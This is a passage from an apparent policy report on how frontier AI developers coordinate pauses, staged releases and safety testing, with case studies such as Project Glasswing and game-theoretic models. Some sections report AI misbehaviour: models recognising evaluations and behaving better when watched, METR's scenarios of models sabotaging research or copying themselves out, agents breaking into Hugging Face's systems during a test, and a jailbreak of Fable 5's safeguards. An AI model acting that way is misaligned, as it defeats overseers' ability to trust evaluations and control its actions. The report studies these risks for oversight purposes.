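Shared pauses make testing less risky for a developer. If it finds a serious danger, its rivals must pause as well, so it loses much less of its lead. But shared pauses also give developers a motive to raise false alarms. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

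They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who must take part | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | Companies that sign a contract | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
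| Mutual auditor | Companies that hire the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Every frontier developer under the law | A regulator | The regulator |

The events of August 2026 show the weakness of the voluntary version. OpenAI found a danger and paused some of its work, but Anthropic judged its own measures sufficient and carried on. Anthropic may have been right, but the company with the most to lose from a pause also decides whether its models are similar enough to need one. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions and treat this one as temporary.

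A pausing agreement gives the other developers a right to complain, and an independent arbitrator could settle disputes. But a company with a valuable model might decide to pay the penalty and continue. If the developers decide together when to resume, those whose models have not failed a test will probably want to resume first, and they may outnumber the one whose model did. An agreement among competitors could also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could instead make pausing a condition of membership.

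They favour the mutual auditor, which they think is close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. One organisation would run the same tests on every participant's models, tell the other participants when a model failed, and decide when they could all resume after a pause. Developers might hesitate to give one auditor so much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. A company would probably agree only if its main competitors did too, so an assurance contract would be a natural way to recruit companies.

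Alaga and Schuett also discuss a variation with separate auditors, and the industry will be closer to it if the companies in the White House accord hire different external auditors. Separate auditors are easier to arrange and may catch different faults, but they would have to agree on what counts as a failure and get their clients' permission to warn one another.

A law would bind even companies that refused to sign anything, but only within its jurisdiction. A developer in another country could keep working during the pause, and rivals bound by the law would still have the same reason to resent waiting.

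None of the four versions specifies how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or which other models count as similar to it. Alaga and Schuett deliberately leave both questions open. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but it is easier to agree on this before anyone has defined "sufficiently". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting, which would at least let companies base their arguments on the same data.

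A shared auditor could also make escape clauses safer. In the three-developer example, Beta and Gamma made four separate judgements at each release and had a 55% chance of a false alarm over ten releases. An auditor would make three, one for each company, and would have much better information. If its error rate were 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm over ten releases would fall to about 14%. But if the auditor made a mistake, such as passing a dangerous model as safe, all three companies would act on it.

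## Staged release when rivals are close behind

A developer that stages a release controls when its own model reaches the public, but it can't control when a rival will offer the same ability. Once anyone can get an equally capable model elsewhere, keeping the first one restricted protects hardly anyone, and its developer still loses customers. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-2 before it had finished releasing the model. How long a stage is worth holding depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they restrict access too.

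### Two stages that ended early

On April 6, 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It first gave access to a few hundred artists, researchers and other chosen users, put everyone else on a waiting list, and watched for misuse such as faked photographs of real people. In July it began inviting a million people from the list. On August 22, the London company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model of roughly similar ability whose weights anyone could download. Users could easily switch off its filter for explicit images. OpenAI dropped the waiting list five weeks later.

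Stable Diffusion may not have caused that decision, because OpenAI was already admitting people quickly and said its safeguards had improved. But the waiting list had lost most of its purpose by then, because anyone still on it could use Stable Diffusion to fake a photograph on a home computer, where nobody was watching for misuse.

A leak can also end a stage of restricted access, even without a rival. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it and accepted a non-commercial licence. Approved applicants received copies of the weights. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. In July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

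Meta could have avoided the leak by keeping LLaMA on its own servers and giving researchers remote access. OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, but it could not stop Stability AI from publicly releasing the weights of a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced the same problem with a more dangerous model in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of April 7, warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public, and to give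 defenders a head start through a programme of the same name as the announcement.

Anthropic and eleven other organisations took part from the start. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gave them the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners use the model through Anthropic's service or one of three cloud companies, so unlike LLaMA's recipients they don't download the weights.

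One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had been in video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have fixed both. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

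By May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing the flaws had become harder than finding them. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where few of the serious flaws had been patched.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 22, 2026 | Number |
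|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate, including some unchecked) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

More patches were on the way, because most maintainers had received their reports only recently. But some maintainers were already overloaded and asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A head start helps defenders less if they can't fix the flaws they find, and a short one may end before they catch up.

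### How access widened

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the total at about 200 and notes that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. The additions included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

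Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, said that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, 63 days after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough.

Fable 5 routes requests about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber restrictions. Anthropic therefore opened the model to the public while keeping its most dangerous abilities at the earlier stage of release.

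Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and it may have made one statement before a final round of testing and the other after it. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. Still, outsiders can't tell how far competition influenced the date. They could have judged this better if Anthropic had said in advance which test result it was waiting for.

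Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it cut off all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases by frontier developers.

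Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change and said officials had worked with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension gave almost no protection against this technique, because attackers could get the same help from models that were still available. But it showed that a developer can move a release back a stage when the model runs on servers it controls.

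ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access for defenders again in August, partly through security companies. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of vetted access that organisations apply for.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI also reserves some cyber abilities for vetted users, but it began by releasing GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. The safeguards applied to everyone, and OpenAI relaxed them for defenders who proved their identity and purpose. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access using a published software flaw. The ordinary version refuses to write a working exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders writes the exploit but won't try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, initially limited to defenders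 of critical infrastructure, will do both.

OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Anthropic had at first restricted a whole model, but its arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI in turn moved towards Anthropic's approach when it gave GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first and reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group.

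The two companies may have influenced each other, but they had other reasons to act alike. Both were working with the US government and had partners such as Cisco and CrowdStrike that wanted the restricted abilities. Their similar schemes are therefore weak evidence of a norm. Vetted access is also limited because DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, so they can't vet the users.

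### What the head start achieved

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) estimates the effects of Glasswing from public records of software flaws. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Mosk counted the flaws disclosed in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, then measured how much faster the count grew at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese firms once the Glasswing firms had access to Mythos Preview. This isolates the model's effect if the counts in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

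Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32. Vendors didn't become detectably slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported.

The two groups had followed similar paths before the launch, and Mosk found no effect when testing a false start date a year earlier. But the Chinese firms are much smaller and work under different disclosure laws. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, with weaker statistical support. That comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme after that, so it misses the later months, when the main effect was largest.

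The number of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure didn't change. The share exploited fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were disclosing so many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Repairing those flaws may prevent later attacks, since the exploits attackers used in the summer of 2026 mostly dated from before the launch. The study was done too early to show whether it will, and its counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

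Many repairs were probably also still to come. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, but Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all the Glasswing firms.

### A game of when to release

Safety frameworks mostly deal with whether to release a model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study when to release it. In their game, a developer has a new model that would help both attackers and defenders, and it chooses between

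- public release, which gives the model to both at once;
- early access, which gives it to defenders now and to everyone after W weeks;
- an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model.

The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker can either detect the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. Once the defender ships a patch, about 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes about nine more weeks. An attacker with a working exploit can do damage every week, in proportion to the number of users still exposed.

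With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance of detecting the flaw in any week it tries. The attacker's chance of building an exploit is 26%, and the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch are 31% and 37%. A step with a 31% chance takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. Shipping takes one week. The average times are therefore

attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

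The last part of the comparison repeats the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, using the lower chances that Landolt and colleagues give it. The calculation covers a single flaw and leaves out the possibility that an attacker could reverse-engineer the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
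| Only the defender (early access) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Public release speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it helps attackers more, so defenders fall further behind. Early access is the only policy under which defenders usually patch a flaw before attackers exploit it.

Landolt and colleagues solve the full game with two flaws over 48 weeks, working backwards from the end. The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 for each week that it withholds the model from the public. A week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched does 1 unit of damage. The best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, while the delay reduces the developer's payoff by 1.2. An advantage lasting all 48 weeks would raise the defender's welfare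 only slightly more, by 3.75 units.

A panel of five language-model "experts" estimated the chances of success from benchmark results and system cards. All five were GPT-5.1, playing roles such as malware specialist and compliance officer. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates in line with the panel's disagreements, early access was still the best policy for Mythos Preview in 95% of 150 trials. But five copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their disagreements probably understate the uncertainty.

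The case for some early access is much stronger than the case for 168 days (24 weeks) in particular. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. The size of the loss from delay is also an assumption, and the developer in the game values the defender's welfare as much as its own. A company that gave the defender's gain less than about a third of the weight it gave its own would rather release the model at once than wait 24 weeks. Mosk's results can't settle the matter either, because the predicted fall in attacks, about a fifth, is too small for that study to detect.

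### Adding a rival

No rival developer appears in the game, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition to future work. The simplest way to add a rival is to suppose that it releases an equal model to everyone after L weeks. Attackers then catch up in week L, even if the first developer is still waiting. If B(w) is the benefit of a head start of w weeks and c is the weekly cost of delay, a developer that plans to wait W weeks gets

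B(min(W, L)) − c·W

Each week of waiting after L has a downside and no benefit. If each week of waiting up to the 24th would be worthwhile without a rival, the best window with a rival is the shorter of 24 weeks and L weeks.

Mosk reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 perform about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months (about 17 to 30 weeks) earlier. A seven-month lag would give defenders their full 24-week head start, but a four-month lag would shorten it by seven weeks. In that case, a patch that takes ten weeks to ship and another nine to reach every user would still be spreading when attackers got the new model.

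Other estimates are longer. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models in general are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

Any such average may be wrong for a particular model. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of how many attack goals a model can achieve. GLM-5.2, which came out ten weeks after Glasswing began, scored 21.4. But rivals may catch up faster once a model is public, because they can train their own models on its answers. Fable 5 has a classifier meant to prevent this.

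American rivals were closer. GPT-5.5-Cyber was released a month after Glasswing began, and The Decoder judged it roughly on par with Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks, although the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored only 40.7 on ExploitBench. Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use an equal model, which may be long after a rival has built one. Even an exact match from OpenAI would not have ended that head start, because OpenAI was vetting its users too.

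L therefore depends on both what rivals can build and what they choose to do. Suppose Alpha gives its model to defenders in week 0 and plans to release it without restrictions in week 24, and Beta has an equal model by week 10. If Beta releases its model immediately, Alpha gains nothing by waiting another 14 weeks. If Beta also waits until week 24, defenders get the full 24 weeks. After week 10, Alpha has a reason to hold back only if it expects Beta to do the same. With more developers, the first unrestricted release ends the protection for everyone, much as the lowest effort set the result in the minimum-effort experiments.

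Developers that wanted to coordinate would also have to agree on when the waiting period starts. If each waited 24 weeks after its own model was ready, Beta would hold back until week 34, ten weeks after Alpha's equally capable model became public. Beta would avoid this useless delay if the period started when defenders first got a model of that class.

A rival's release also changes how much a weakness in a model's safeguards matters. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Anthropic, severity under the current proposal depends on how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. It also depends on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including other models. The same jailbreak would therefore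 score lower once a rival had released an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Who gets to go first

A developer that gives some companies early access can favour them over others. Anthropic chose the Glasswing launch partners itself. All are headquartered in the United States, and Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and any competitor left out of the programme had to use weaker models.

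Independent researchers had a similar grievance. Many earn bounties by reporting flaws in large companies' software, and they now had to compete with those companies' staff, who were using a model that outsiders couldn't get. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding flaws in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, although an earlier decline may explain part of the difference. They found about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code and were no less active overall. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have reached firms outside it, but the study doesn't measure the researchers' earnings.

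Anthropic's best defence is that its partners' repairs also protect other people, since anyone who installs a patch for Windows or Linux benefits from it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Someone also has to get the model first, because releasing it to everyone would give it to attackers too, and withholding it from everyone would leave defenders without it.

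This is a good reason to start with companies whose code many others use, but a weaker reason to include a bank, whose repairs mainly protect itself and its customers. The restricted release doesn't help Chinese and Russian firms, even though people in many countries use Chinese phones and routers. Mosk concludes that it creates a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

The tiers introduced in October answer part of the objection. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic publishes the main factors in its decisions, lets organisations apply, and aims to respond within seven business days. But individuals can get only Defense Access, one of the three tiers. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government, while existing Glasswing members move to that tier without new approval for current models. The companies Anthropic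 picked in the spring have therefore kept some of their advantage.

Unfair vetting would also make staged release harder to sustain. A company that can't get a restricted model from one developer will look for a similar one elsewhere, so the more customers a developer turns away, the more a rival can earn by selling to anyone.

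## Verification: whether anyone can tell that a developer complied

If a developer skips tests, its rivals can respond by skipping theirs. Fear of this response gives the developer a reason to keep testing, but rivals can respond only if they notice the breach. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale and read what the company publishes about it, but nearly all the testing takes place inside the company.

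### How delay weakens the threat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each developer gets 10 points per release if both test and 4 if both skip testing. A developer that skips alone gets 12. If each developer permanently stops testing once it notices a breach, a developer does at least as well by testing as by skipping when the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.25, provided that any breach is detected before the next release.

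Suppose instead that noticing takes k releases. A developer that cheats gains 2 points on each of the first k releases and loses 6 on every later one. Cheating doesn't pay if the discounted losses are at least as large as the gains:

6δᵏ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.25. The last column of the table covers a developer that discounts the future only because the current release might decide who wins the race. The developer's discount factor is one minus the probability that the release decides the race.

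| Releases before the rival notices (k) | Lowest discount factor at which testing pays | Highest chance of a decisive release at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 16% |

Frontier developers release several models a year, so a company that hid its skipped tests for a year could easily reach k = 4. It would then cheat if it thought its next model had even a one-in-three chance of deciding the race.

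A chance of discovery can be enough to deter cheating. If each skipped test has a probability q of coming to light before the next release, a developer does better by testing when its discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + 3q). A developer with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep testing if an inspector checked one release in three at random, provided that the developer couldn't predict which ones and the inspector never missed a breach. If the inspector caught only 80% of breaches, it would have to check about 42% of releases.

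Visibility also helps in a stag hunt, because evidence that a rival tests can raise a developer's trust above the threshold.

Governments face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that each decide, at a public review date, whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. Each prefers both pausing to both advancing, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring helps only if it uncovers an advance early enough for the other country to respond. Neither country will pay more for verification than it gains from cooperating. For each developer in the example above, that gain is 6 points per release.

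### Capabilities that rivals can't see

A developer can hide progress on its next model as well as skipped tests. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that have agreed to advance no faster than safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, when the other deploys its new model.

A firm that secretly starts racing gains ground until its rival finds out, after a lag of L. If a firm doing safety research advances at a fraction g of racing speed, the racing firm is ahead by L(1 − g) at that point. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at racing speed.

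Whether the firms can resist this temptation depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, they can't sustain restraint even with a very short lag. When it is high enough, they can sustain it with any lag, because a firm that races is too likely to ruin itself. Between these two levels, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a maximum, L*, at which a firm gains exactly as much from racing in secret as from restraint.

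The longest tolerable lag, L*, is very sensitive to the danger. With the growth and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and a constant danger whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, their formula gives an L* of 0.09 units of time for a danger of 0.6 and 0.61 for a danger of 0.9. A 50% increase in danger therefore makes L* about seven times as long. These units don't correspond to days or months, so we can't tell from this example whether a three-month lag is too long.

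The model probably understates the temptation to race in secret. It assumes that an AI system earns nothing until deployment, but real developers use unreleased systems in their own research, which could help them extend a hidden lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' race model implies the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Teams in that model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so they can also use information about a rival to punish it. Frontier developers release systems repeatedly and can adjust to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more relevant to them unless they expect the next release to settle the race.

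Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This would shorten or remove the lag between internal progress and outsiders learning of it. Kaplan's proposal for independent evaluators inside companies would have a similar effect.

### What is hard to see about testing

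The easiest fact to establish is that somebody ran tests. SecureBio published the dates on which it got access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivered its reports, so outsiders don't have to take OpenAI's word for that part of the testing. When only the developer's staff test a model, outsiders usually have only the company's account. For Grok 4, they at first had just the word of xAI's safety adviser.

Even a dated report by outsiders may describe a slightly different model from the one released. OpenAI supplied SecureBio with updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days before the launch. Developers often have good reasons for late changes, including fixes that the testers asked for, but a result from one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

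It is harder to tell whether the tests were any good than whether they were run. A developer can run every test in its safety framework and still learn little if it gives the model poor tools or too few attempts. The resulting low score looks the same as a harmless model's. Specialists are still working out what a good test requires. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

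It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether the results affected the release, because that depends on what the company would have done with different results. A developer that found nothing alarming and launched on schedule looks the same from outside as one that found a serious problem and ignored it. A delay doesn't prove that the results mattered either, since the company may have been waiting for more computing capacity or a better marketing date. The best evidence would be a launch plan and thresholds that the company had fixed before it saw any results.

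Staged release is easier to check than testing. If a company promised to wait 24 weeks before selling a model to everyone but started after ten, customers would know. But outsiders often don't know who has early access. They also can't tell whether anyone is looking for problems during a stage, or whether the developer widened access because early use went well or because a rival was about to launch.

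### Use inside the company

A developer could test a model thoroughly before public release, but only after using it internally for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release is necessary but leaves much of the danger unaddressed.

METR compares pre-deployment testing with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main risk is to the person who uses the product. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR points out that people who study dangerous pathogens must meet strict security requirements long before they have anything to release.

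Stopping internal use ends some of these risks, but theft remains possible as long as the company keeps the weights. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It says they should at least test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company.

The accidents of 2026 support METR's argument. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, so testing harmed another company without any public release.

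A norm of testing before internal use would cover more of the danger than a norm of testing before release, but it would be much harder for rivals to check. Everyone knows the date of a public launch, whereas internal use may begin with one team trying a half-trained version, and the company can decide later what counted as "widespread" use. Developers might find it easier to sustain a norm of testing before release, even though it protects less, because they can see when it applies.

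### Models that recognise tests

A developer can also test in good faith and get misleading results because the model detects the test and behaves differently. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, it sometimes behaved somewhat worse.

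The problem has continued in newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may understate the problem, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of realistic situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 1% of tests, on average. If they run 100 independent tests, they have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be 0.6%.

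When a model can tell that it is being tested, developers have more trouble trusting one another's results as well as their own. A rival that reads a report of no problems has to ask whether the tests took place, were well designed, and showed the model's normal behaviour. Outside testers can't solve this problem just by being independent. They can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, but that comparison requires records that only the developer has.

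Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most when the test measures how it chooses to behave. It matters less for capability tests, because a model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it might have held back.

### Who checks now

The main government tester in the United States is a small centre in the Commerce Department, which the Trump administration renamed in 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with it in August 2024. MeriTalk says the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, followed in May 2026, according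 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Under the new agreements, the centre can evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access can help the centre find out what a model can do, but the agreements are voluntary.

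Around the same time, Microsoft agreed to work with the UK's AI Security Institute on high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. *The New Standard* (McCann, 2026), a trade-press article about these arrangements, describes a "growing, if informal, expectation" that outsiders will examine frontier models before release. Bicchieri would call this a normative expectation if developers held it about one another. One journalist's impression is weak evidence that they do, but five competitors have accepted the same kind of testing, which is consistent with such an expectation.

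Rivals have since been able to learn less from the American centre. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

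ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

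Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

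Neither story shows that anyone has changed a test result. But a developer will find it harder to believe that a rival's model passed if it suspects that political favour affected the result. The centre can't easily dispel that suspicion while it publishes nothing.

Private evaluators fill part of the gap, but they work under contract with the companies they test. They are beginning to look beyond public releases. A May 2026 METR report, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

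| Tester | What it can examine | What rivals can read |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Everything, including half-trained versions | The system card |
| CAISSI | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | No public reviews since the pause in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Some reports on named models |
| METR, SecureBio and other private evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Reports, sometimes subject to the developer's approval |

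### A testing framework that nobody can read

The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would work with the government before releasing advanced models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by August 3. The tests would assess models' hacking abilities, but the official who announced them didn't immediately say which measures the government would use or how it would report the results.

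The next day, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios expected the rules to cover confidentiality, security, and government access to models up to 30 days before release. It wasn't clear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments. The order also classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities.

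CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still had not published its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments.

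The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.

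Another 28 of the 30 records were messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identified trusted partners cleared for early access. Around that time, OpenAI gave both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. The messages may concern those releases, but the government's list doesn't name the companies or models. The messages do show that officials helped decide who got a model first, so some of the staging that outsiders saw in 2026 may reflect government pressure more than a norm among developers.

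The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, which developers could train their models on, and detailed results, which might help attackers. It is a much weaker reason to hide how long the government gets to examine a model or which companies have agreed to take part.

The secrecy limits how much the framework can support a shared norm. The companies at the August meetings know the rules and know that the other attendees do too, but a company that wasn't invited can't follow rules it hasn't seen. If a participant gave the government five days with a model instead of thirty, customers and researchers wouldn't find out, and even if they did, they wouldn't know whether the company had broken a rule.

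### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor inside a company could check much of what rivals can't. The auditor would need to see more than the finished system card, because a developer writes the card after deciding what to disclose.

| Question | Evidence the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model it released? | Dated test logs, and matching digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights |
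| Could the tests have found the danger? | A version without safeguards, every transcript including discarded runs, and permission to run its own tests |
| Did the results affect the release? | The thresholds and launch plan from before the tests, and a record of the final decision |
| Was the model already in use? | Logs of internal access since training began, and reports of accidents |
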